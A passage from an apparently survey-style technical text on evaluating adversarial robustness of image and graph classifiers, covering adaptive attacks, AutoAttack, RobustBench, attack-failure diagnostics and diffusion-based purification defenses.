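The attack averaged over random noise to smooth out the jumps. The noise had a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the perturbation budget. At each of 100 steps, the attack estimated the slope of this average from 20,000 random perturbations, for a total of two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16% for the k-WTA network with adversarial training, and from 13.1% to 0% for one without it.

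Adversarial training alone gives a network of this type more than 40% accuracy under attack, so adding k-WTA removed nearly all of that benefit. The same thing happened with thermometer encoding in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues saw it in several combined defenses whose training attack was too weak.

### Asymmetrical adversarial training

The k-WTA tests had obvious gaps. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of another defense, asymmetrical adversarial training, had done everything right, and expected it to withstand attacks.

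This defense adds one detector per class to an ordinary classifier. The dog detector, for example, learns to give high scores to pictures of dogs and low scores to everything else, including pictures that an attacker has altered to raise the detector's score. When the classifier labels an image "dog", the system rejects the image if the dog detector's score is below a threshold.

An attacker has to fool both parts. Let zᵢ be the classifier's score for class i, hᵢ the score of the detector for class i, and y the true class. The designers' attack maximized

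- the highest zᵢ among the wrong classes, minus z_y, for as long as the classifier was still right
- the highest hᵢ among the wrong classes, once the classifier was wrong.

The mistake is in the second line. If the classifier answers "dog" while the cat detector has the highest score, the attack uses its budget to raise the cat score. The system checks only the dog score, which is too low, so it rejects the image. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. This loss is inconsistent, so the attack could fail even with a perfect optimizer.

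They corrected this by choosing a target class t in advance and using it for both parts. The attack raises z_t until it slightly exceeds every other class score, then raises only h_t. They ran it for 100 steps with each of the nine wrong classes as the target and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

The designers had also proposed a version with no separate classifier, which picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. They attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes, but this doesn't change the prediction if the correct class's score rises by the same amount. A corrected attack reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is less than ordinary adversarial training provides. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so the remaining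 robustness may be real, although nobody has proved it.

### How to design an attack on a particular defense

Tramèr and colleagues describe both their failed and successful attacks, because earlier re-evaluations had mostly shown only the final attack and gave designers little idea of how to find one. They first read each defense's paper and code for reasons the original attack might have failed. Then they wrote the simplest loss that expressed the attacker's aim, tried to maximize it, and examined what went wrong before changing anything. They added a component only when a simpler attack had failed, because a simple attack's failure is much easier to diagnose.

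The table shows four more of their CIFAR-10 results. The budget is 8/255 or nearly so, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | Problem with the designers' attack | Accuracy under that attack | Accuracy in the 2020 re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps, and too small | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Numerically unstable gradients | 57% | under 5% |
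| Mixup inference | Averaged the results of failed attacks | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Did not average over the randomness | 35% | 15% |

Ensemble diversity is a defense that trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. Breaking it took almost no insight. Tripling the attack's step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps reduced it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three repeats to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

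For the defense based on error-correcting codes, the designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where the solid-gray bound is about 10%. This gap was a warning sign, but they presented the curve as evidence against gradient masking. The high accuracy came from a pair of operations that cancel out mathematically but ruin the gradient on a computer. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations for the attack.

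Several defenses look for something unusual about adversarial images. The Odds Are Odd, for example, adds noise to an image and checks how much the class scores change. PGD produces images with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images abnormally close to the boundary between two classes, so the check catches both. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its class scores matched those of a clean image from another class. The defense's designers had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. Matching the scores reduced this to 17%, and also averaging over the noise reduced it to zero, so the detector flagged clean images more often than adversarial ones.

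Complicated attack objectives also weakened some evaluations. One detector measures how many steps it takes to attack an image. Its designers tested it with an attack that summed four losses, apparently without balancing them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial image and searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both of the detector's checks. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

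### AutoAttack

A wrong step size or too few steps is a mistake that an evaluator can correct without understanding the defense. In March 2020, a month after Tramèr and colleagues first published their work, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack to remove such choices altogether. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

1. APGD-CE, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss.
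2. APGD-DLR, the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the class scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary into a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, a black-box random search that changes square patches of the image and uses up to 5,000 queries.

The step size in APGD starts at twice the budget, so the attack can cross the whole allowed region in one step. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks the loss after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. The search is therefore wide at first and finer later. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the best value differs from model to model. Croce and Hein compared APGD with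 six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

The other loss deals with the overconfident models whose gradients a computer rounds to zero. In its basic form it is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the true class has a score of 10 and the next two classes have 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, so the attacker no longer has to notice that the scores are too large and rescale them by hand.

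Croce and Hein used the same AutoAttack settings for every model, dataset and threat model. They tested more than 50 models from 35 papers, of which 49 were deterministic. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but its designers had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which takes far more computation. AutoAttack also lowered all nine reported figures for randomized defenses, seven of them by more than 10 points. For these, Croce and Hein used EOT and left out FAB, which doesn't suit models with random outputs.

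These corrections changed which methods looked best. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10. Seven of the 24 other models tested at the same budget had higher reported accuracy than that network but lower accuracy when re-evaluated. They included the two with the highest reported figures, 68.7% and 66.9%, which fell to 36.45% and 26.93%. On the model reported at 68.7%, APGD left accuracy at 71.40% with the cross-entropy loss and 37.54% with the new loss, so changing the loss function accounted for nearly the whole correction.

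None of the four attacks would have been enough on its own. APGD with the new loss was the most reliable, and was at most 12 points worse than the best attack on any model. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. Square Attack was the strongest on all nine MNIST models.

### RobustBench and comparable baselines

Two figures for robust accuracy are comparable only if they come from the same data, budget and attack. Before 2020, people who proposed a new attack mostly tested it on the same two or three well-known models, and results on one of these differed by only hundredths of a point. RobustBench, which grew out of Croce and Hein's table of results, standardizes these conditions. Croce and colleagues set one budget for each dataset and kind of change, and run AutoAttack themselves on the trained models that designers submit. They label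 results they haven't been able to check as unverified, and mark models trained on extra data, which gives a clear advantage. By 2021 they had published more than 80 of the trained models, so anyone could test a new attack on the same networks.

They accept a defense only if it has three properties:

- Its gradients are not generally zero.
- It always gives the same output for the same input.
- It does not run an optimization loop when it classifies an image.

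These rules exclude most of the defenses that caused shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients in 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses, unless they come with a proof, often obstruct the attack without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works on all of them. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the ranking and say they will relax them if a reliable test appears.

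AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies all three conditions. It therefore gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, which is a sign of masked gradients. In 2021, the only entry with this warning was a k-WTA network, which had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it with 30 random restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. The ranking has a separate column for the best-known accuracy, the lowest figure from any valid attack, including attacks submitted by outsiders.

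This column affects the 2026 ranking. Bunzel gives the leading CIFAR-10 model 75.28% robust accuracy. In RobustBench's software package, Croce and colleagues list what appears to be the same model, a network modified by a method called MeanSparse, with the same clean accuracy but only 73.10% robust accuracy, which puts it second to a network with 73.71%. The package gives best-known figures, so 75.28% is probably the AutoAttack result, and another attack has since defeated the model on a further 2% of images. Both networks date from 2024. The best figure was 59.53% in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests and 66.56% in 2021, so progress has slowed.

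A fixed baseline also affects how much clean accuracy robust models appear to lose. The package includes one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The leading robust models have only about one point less clean accuracy than that network. Bunzel objects that RobustBench lacks proper undefended baselines, and compared with the best undefended classifier, the loss is nearly six points.

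### Can a standard test replace an adaptive one?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. They regard any fixed set of attacks as a sanity check, and want designers to put all their effort into attacking the weakest part of their own defense. They note that AutoAttack does not apply directly to many of the thirteen defenses they broke, such as those that detect and reject adversarial images. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen, and it only partly broke two that they had broken completely.

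Croce and Hein start instead from cases where designers had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines and still produced badly inflated figures, so good advice was evidently not enough. A test that requires no decisions gives the same result whoever runs it, whereas the result of an adaptive evaluation depends on the attacker's skill and patience. One defense may score lower than another because someone worked harder to break it. Adaptive evaluations also need people willing to carry them out. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks on published defenses, and Croce and colleagues say that too few did.

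The two positions are closer than they sound. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack, and the RobustBench team describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as "complementary". The remaining dispute is over how far to trust a model that has passed only the standard test.

Results on the four shared defenses were mixed. On k-WTA, the hand-designed attack did much better, reducing accuracy to 0.16%, compared with 18.50% for AutoAttack. But AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of two ensemble diversity models from a reported 30% or more to 1.02% and 0%, without anyone examining the defense. On an adversarially trained version of ME-Net, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 26.3%, while the attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it only to 32%. The two groups may have tested slightly different networks, but hand-designed attacks can evidently miss adversarial examples too.

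The known gaps are mostly small for the kinds of model that RobustBench accepts, at 0.02 points for the 2021 leader and probably about two points for the MeanSparse network. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the best-known figure for a model falls only if someone attacks the model.

### A randomized ensemble that passes AutoAttack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found a much larger gap. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end, very slowly and for at most one pass through the data. The front end hardly changes the image. It also should not obstruct gradients, because it is fully differentiable and has a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients flow. Even so, one such CIFAR-10 model kept 75% accuracy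 under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, compared with 91% on clean images.

Square Attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 1%, so the full suite would have exposed its weakness. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three of these models into an ensemble that picks one at random for each query. Square Attack compares the model's outputs before and after a change to the input, and the random switching makes these comparisons unreliable. The ensemble kept 74% accuracy against Square Attack alone and 70% against Square Attack combined with AutoAttack's gradient attacks. A BPDA attack that ignored the front end when computing gradients reduced its accuracy to 3%.

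The most extreme result came from classifiers first adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget of 2/255. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Model with front end | Clean | After gradient attacks | After Square Attack as well | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

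The adaptive attack was simple. Because the front end changes so little, Boytsov and colleagues used APGD from AutoAttack to make adversarial images for the classifiers without it, then gave these images to the complete system. AutoAttack's optimizer was already strong enough, and they only had to work out which network to attack with it.

Boytsov and colleagues obtained the 90.8% by adding Square Attack, but not FAB, to AutoAttack's official version for randomized models, which consists of APGD with EOT alone, rather than by running the standard suite of four attacks. Their test was stricter than the recommended version alone, which would have left 92.4%. The ensemble would be ineligible for RobustBench because it is random. The single model would be eligible, and its 41.0% is also far too high, but its drop from 92.4% to 41.0% under Square Attack would far exceed the threshold for the warning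 flag.

AutoAttack failed when the models both masked their gradients and switched at random, since the masking stopped the gradient attacks and the switching stopped Square Attack. Randomness alone was not enough to stop it. When Boytsov and colleagues built random ensembles from three different types of network without a front end, AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average accuracy of their members under PGD. One of the simple checks from 2019 would still have revealed the problem, because the accuracy of the models with a front end did not reach zero even at a budget of 1, which places no limit on the attack. Boytsov and colleagues conclude that an adaptive attack is essential, but still consider automatic tests a useful baseline.

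### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks can classify the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, using the features of each node and its neighbors. The attacker adds or removes links, either before training (poisoning) or afterwards (evasion). *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) surveyed 49 published defenses and found that virtually none had been tested against an adaptive attack.

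The researchers sorted 49 defenses for graph networks by type and, before running any experiments, chose seven to attack, usually the most cited of each type. All seven were less robust than their designers had reported. Most were little or no better than an undefended graph network, and some were worse. The study did not test adversarial training and similar methods, which had held up best for images, and it does not show that the other 42 defenses fail.

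The worst result was for SVD-GCN, which replaces the table of links A with a simplified, low-rank version before classifying the nodes. This filters out most of the links that an ordinary attack adds, and it also makes the gradients unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the simplification with an approximation while they searched for the attack:

simplify(A + δ) ≈ simplify(A) + δ × w

Here δ is the attacker's change to the links. Each link also has a weight w that estimates how well it will survive the filter, so the attack can concentrate on links that get through. As with BPDA, the resulting graph was tested on the real defense. On Cora ML, a standard dataset, changing 5% of the links after training reduced accuracy to 9%, and changing 2.5% before training reduced it to 24%.

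Mujkanovic and colleagues also recorded how long some of the attacks took to develop. Their first working attack on SVD-GCN took three days, while the one on Jaccard-GCN, which deletes links between dissimilar nodes, took half an hour. Other attacks required a series of adjustments. The researchers found the effort hard to estimate, but they could often reuse the adjustments on the next defense. They argue that anyone who proposes a defense should make a reasonable effort of this kind to break it.

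They also published the altered graphs from all their attacks as a quick test for new models, which people can run without knowing how to design attacks. A model that does badly on these graphs is not robust. Doing well shows only that the model resisted attacks designed for other defenses, so they recommend the test as a first step before an adaptive one.

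## 2022 to 2026: checking that the attack itself works

When an attack fails, researchers have to find out whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak. With the 2019 checklist, they do this mostly by looking for results that make no sense, such as an unlimited attack that sometimes fails. Since 2022, researchers have also tested attacks more directly, by hiding an adversarial image that the attack should find, by monitoring the attack as it runs, and by comparing different implementations of the same attack.

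### A hidden adversarial image

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare the evaluation of a defense to a mathematical proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing out a faulty step, without showing that the theorem is false. Critics of a defense have normally had to do the equivalent of disproving the theorem, by producing adversarial images. Zimmermann and colleagues propose a way to find the faulty step instead. They rebuild the defended network so that an adversarial image certainly exists near every test image, then run the original attack on the rebuilt network. If the attack misses these images, its failure on the real network is no evidence of robustness.

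They build a new network for each test image, as follows.

1. Draw 999 random images around the test image, all within the perturbation budget. Draw one more at a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel value has moved up or down by the full budget.
2. Run all of these through the network, stopping just before the last layer, and record the values there.
3. Train a new last layer with only two classes. It must put the test image and the 999 inner images in class 0 and the corner image in class 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
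4. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from the test image, and record whether it finds any allowed image in class 1.

The corner image is within the budget and belongs to the other class, so there is at least one adversarial image to find. Everything before the last layer stays the same, so a component that obstructs gradients in the real defense still obstructs them in the test. Zimmermann and colleagues also scaled the new layer's scores to the range of the old ones, because very large or very small scores can stop a weak attack. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 0.95.

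Even a weak attack can pass a test that is too easy, so Zimmermann and colleagues also try random changes, about as many as the attack makes queries. An attack that does no better than the random changes has failed, whatever its score. To make the test harder, the evaluator can add more inner images or move the dividing line between the classes closer to the corner image. But if the test is too hard, even a good attack will fail it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random changes still do much worse.

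Three attacks on the same defense reduced its accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. On harder versions of the test, the two weaker attacks found fewer of the hidden images, while the strongest still found all of them.

Detectors need two versions of the test, and a sound attack passes both. In the first, the hidden image must also get past the detector. But the detector may rarely flag images in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The second version therefore requires the attack to find an adversarial image that the detector does flag.

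### What the scores show

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

In one of these, a defense by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the hidden image only 4% of the time because of a coding error. The network's batch normalization layers rescale values using statistics of the data, and the evaluation code had not frozen those statistics, so the network behaved differently while under attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and accuracy on the real defense fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

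The other was a detector whose designers had attacked only the classifier. Their attack scored 0.26 on the first version of the test and 0.63 on the reversed one. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

A low score shows that the attack is too weak to support the claim, but it doesn't measure how robust the defense is. Any adversarial images the attack found are still valid. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses still failed the test, which suggests that even better attacks exist. One of them was Tramèr and colleagues' attack on mixup inference, which they had said could be improved. Other researchers have since used the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a pass rate of only 60% for that defense's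 original evaluation.

A high score proves less, because two faulty evaluations passed. In one, the designers had attacked the predicted class instead of the true class. If the network initially misclassified an image, their attack could push it to the right answer and so raise the measured accuracy. The test can't detect this error, because the rebuilt network classifies every unaltered image correctly, and the evaluation got a perfect score. In the other evaluation, random changes found the hidden image more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test hard enough to be informative.

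They therefore call the test a necessary condition for a good evaluation. The test has to be adapted for networks without an ordinary last layer, and they want designers of unusual defenses to write their own versions. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) proposes a related method that plants the test examples, or canaries, during training. The paper reports weaknesses that standard evaluations had missed, in both certified and uncertified defenses.

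### Six indicators of attack failure

The hidden-image test can show that an attack is weak, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes how to check an attack's behavior for signs of six specific problems, and how to fix each one.

| Indicator | What sets it off | Underlying problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Shattered gradients | BPDA |
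| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Noisy or random gradients | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack's last image fails but an earlier one worked | Faulty attack code | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving at the end | Too few steps or a poor step size | Adjust both |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defense | Attack the complete defense |
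| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | The attack gets stuck where no adversarial image exists | Change the loss function |

For incomplete optimization, they keep track of the best loss so far and measure how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps:

D = |best loss at the end − best loss ten steps earlier| / (largest best loss − smallest best loss)

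Suppose an attack lowers its loss from 5 to 1, and the best loss it had reached ten steps before the end was 1.1. Then D = 0.1/4, or 2.5%, which exceeds the 1% threshold, so the attack needs more steps or a different step size.

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few images before running the attack, because attacking thousands of images with useless gradients wastes time. After the run, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure. If none of these has appeared and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries it with no limit on how much it can change the image.

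Silent success was common. Pintor and colleagues found the underlying fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. All four returned the last image of the run, even if it did not fool the model and an earlier one had.

One of their examples was k-WTA, the defense that makes the loss jump. The original attack left it with 67% accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images and set off four indicators. The loss was unstable on all ten images checked. On 23% of images the attack had found an adversarial image and then lost it, and on 11% it was still improving when it stopped. With no limit on how much it could change an image, the attack failed on four images out of ten.

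Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random perturbations, made the code return the best image and ran more steps. Accuracy fell to 9%, but the attack had still not finished on 6% of images, and the unlimited version failed on two out of ten. They concluded that a stronger attack might do better, as had already happened when Tramèr and colleagues used ten times as many perturbations.

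The indicators can also show when a standard attack doesn't suit a defense. APGD with the cross-entropy loss left defensive distillation with 99% accuracy, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 0%. Cross-entropy worked better on a detector called Turning a Weakness into a Strength, leaving it with 3% accuracy, compared with 68% under DLR. In both cases, at least one indicator flagged the version of the attack that failed.

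Pintor and colleagues warn that an evaluation may be wrong even if it triggers no indicators. A triggered indicator is harder to interpret when nobody has found a better attack. In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS in 2022, they tested six well-regarded robust models, five of them from RobustBench, with both versions of APGD. With an unlimited perturbation budget, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. But they didn't report a lower accuracy for any model. An attack that gets stuck with an unlimited budget may still work well at 8/255, so the triggered indicators are a reason to try other loss functions, not evidence that the published figures are wrong.

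Such warning signs deserve attention even for trusted methods. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an automated testing tool, cites a finding that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, shows gradient masking at certain batch sizes and learning rates. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine learning for reading ballots, describes an iterative attack that left one network with 16% accuracy, when the correct figure was 0% because the attack could change every pixel to any value. The researchers traced the failure to gradient masking under the cross-entropy loss and then refined APGD.

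### AttackBench and the code behind an attack

Most evaluators run attacks from a software library, so the result also depends on how well someone else wrote the code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The implementations came from six libraries and from the attacks' inventors.

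Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute an answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. Giving every attack the same number of steps would be unfair, because one step may involve several computations and some attacks restart many times. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an attack has used them up, the wrapper returns only correct answers and zero gradients, so the code keeps running without making progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial image found, so an attack still gets credit if it finds one but fails to return it.

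Their measure of quality, optimality, covers all perturbation budgets at once. For each image, they record the smallest change with which each attack succeeded. An attack with a fixed budget has to search for this by doubling or halving the budget and then narrowing the range. The smallest change that any of the attacks found counts as the best known. Plotting accuracy against budget gives one curve for each attack and one for this best-known result. A better attack has less area under its curve, because accuracy falls sooner. The score is

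optimality = (A − area for this attack) / (A − area for the best-known result)

where A is clean accuracy multiplied by ε₀, the budget at which the best-known result reaches zero accuracy. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, so A is 9. If the best-known area is 3 and an attack's area is 4.5, its optimality is 4.5/6, or 75%. An attack that never succeeds scores 0. The final ranking uses the average over several models.

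Scores varied widely between versions of the same attack. The table shows results for PGD, with a limit on the overall size of the change to each image, against an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

| Library | Success with unlimited changes | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 100% | 96.1% |
| Torchattacks | 100% | 93.9% |
| Foolbox | 100% | 93.6% |
| AdvLib | 100% | 78.5% |
| DeepRobust | 21.1% | 51.4% |

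With default settings, DeepRobust's version of the attack usually failed to fool an undefended network, even with no limit on how much it could change the input. AdvLib's versions of other attacks were often among the best, so a library's general reputation is a poor guide to how well its version of any one attack works.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper, highlights that APGD's optimality on CIFAR-10 drops from 90.9% in the original implementation to 26% in the ART library when the limit is on the sum of all the pixel changes. With the usual limit on each pixel, the scores were 97.5% and 77.5%. The full paper traces the larger gap to a default setting: ART restarts the attack five times and the original only once, so ART's version ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. An evaluator without a limit on passes would probably see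 a smaller difference.

An attack's original code isn't always its best implementation. On ImageNet, with a limit on the overall size of the change to the image, the original APGD scored 36.2% and AdvLib's version scored 95.9%. The original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's version used the DLR loss by default.

Some of the optimality scores don't fit the definition. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Torchattacks' APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its success rate was 5.2%, which is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. Its optimality should therefore be 0, but Cinà and colleagues list it as 66.2%. They report that the same code matched the original when given one image at a time, so the fault is probably in how it runs on batches under their wrapper. Low scores in the tables are best treated as a reason to inspect the code.

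A high score has limits too, because it compares an attack only with the best result from the attacks tested, and all of them may miss the same adversarial images. The average also hides failures on particular defenses. When the change to each pixel was limited, the original version of FAB scored 98.1% on one adversarially trained model and 0.8% on a k-WTA network. Someone with a new defense can use AttackBench to choose a well-written attack, but still has to check that it works on that defense. Cinà and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that this matters outside research, because the European AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and a certificate based on a weak attack would be worthless.

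### The path of an attack as evidence

An evaluator can also examine how an attack progresses from step to step. The 2019 guide recommended plotting the loss to see whether an attack was stuck. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested whether a smooth path is also a sign that the model is robust, using a small network trained in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale pictures of clothing. The accuracies below are under PGD with 20 steps and three random starts.

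| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule recorded the loss at every step on 3,000 images per model. The two adversarially trained models had nearly the same loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that the shape of the loss curve does not reliably measure robustness.

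The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two models' accuracies differ by only about two points and their curves should look similar. The comparison does show that an attack's path at one budget may reveal little about robustness at a larger one.

Durgule also measured how closely the gradients at successive steps agreed in direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Surprisingly, the more robust model, trained at 0.2, averaged only 0.198 at the first step, while the model trained at 0.1 averaged 0.758. The steadiness of a model's gradients is therefore not enough to tell whether the model is robust.

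Durgule found that the number of steps before the model's first mistake was more informative. The ordinary model usually failed after one step, while many images survived all 20 steps on the model trained at 0.2. But the share of images that survive to the end is almost the same as robust accuracy, so this measure partly repeats the result it is supposed to explain. The study also covers only one small network and one dataset.

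Designers still use the behavior of attacks to support new claims. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports several such checks for a randomized CIFAR-10 defense with 86.81% clean accuracy. The defense's accuracy fell to 81.81% under Square Attack and to 76.63% under AutoAttack's version for randomized models. This is the expected order, but Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles showed that it is weak evidence for a randomized defense.

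The paper also reports that accuracy under PGD kept falling as the number of steps rose from 10 to 100, and treats this as a sign that the gradients are informative. The continued drop may equally mean that 100 steps were too few.

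## 2022 to 2026: diffusion-based purification and its successive corrections

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues re-tested in 2018, use a generative model to clean up an image before classifying it. In 2022 researchers revived this approach with diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, and reported higher robust accuracy than adversarial training. Later tests lowered the reported accuracy several times, and some of those tests contained errors themselves.

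### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used one to build a defense called DiffPure.

1. Add random noise to the input, enough to drown out an attacker's changes but not the content of the picture.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model, in many small steps.
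3. Give the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

The first step computes

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

where x is the input, n is fresh random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure goes a tenth of the way through the diffusion model's noise schedule, where α is about 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Pixel values in these models run from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.06, and the noise is roughly five times as large.

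Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images more alike. But noise also erases details the classifier needs, so robust accuracy in their tests first rose and then fell as they added more. Diffusion-based purification is attractive because it works with an existing classifier and isn't designed around one kind of attack.

Attacking diffusion-based purification also takes a lot of computation and memory. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and on CIFAR-10 there are 100 steps, each a full pass through a large network. Ordinary software keeps the intermediate values of all the steps in memory until it has computed the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB. The gradients are also noisy because every run uses fresh random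 numbers, so an attacker has to average over many runs with EOT.

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer solves the equation only approximately. They ran AutoAttack with 20 EOT samples on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and reported 70.64% robust accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable adversarially trained network.

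When they removed the noise with a version of the same process that adds no fresh randomness, accuracy fell to 39.86%. They took this to mean that randomness makes the defense more robust. The result now looks like a warning sign, because it could equally have meant that randomness was only stopping the attack they used. Later tests brought the standard version's accuracy down to nearly the same level.

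### From 71% to 46%

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with two classifiers, WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and got similar results of 70.64% and 71.29%. Later papers don't always make clear which figure they are correcting.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed gradients through a shortened version that fits in memory and tested the resulting images on the full defense. With the smaller classifier, accuracy was 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients and 46.84% under PGD with surrogate gradients, so more than a third of DiffPure's apparent robustness under PGD came from poor gradients.

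They also found that AutoAttack was the weaker attack here, leaving 63.60% robust accuracy. Another purification defense, GDMP, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. One such classifier had 69.03% robust accuracy on its own and 58.24% with purification added.

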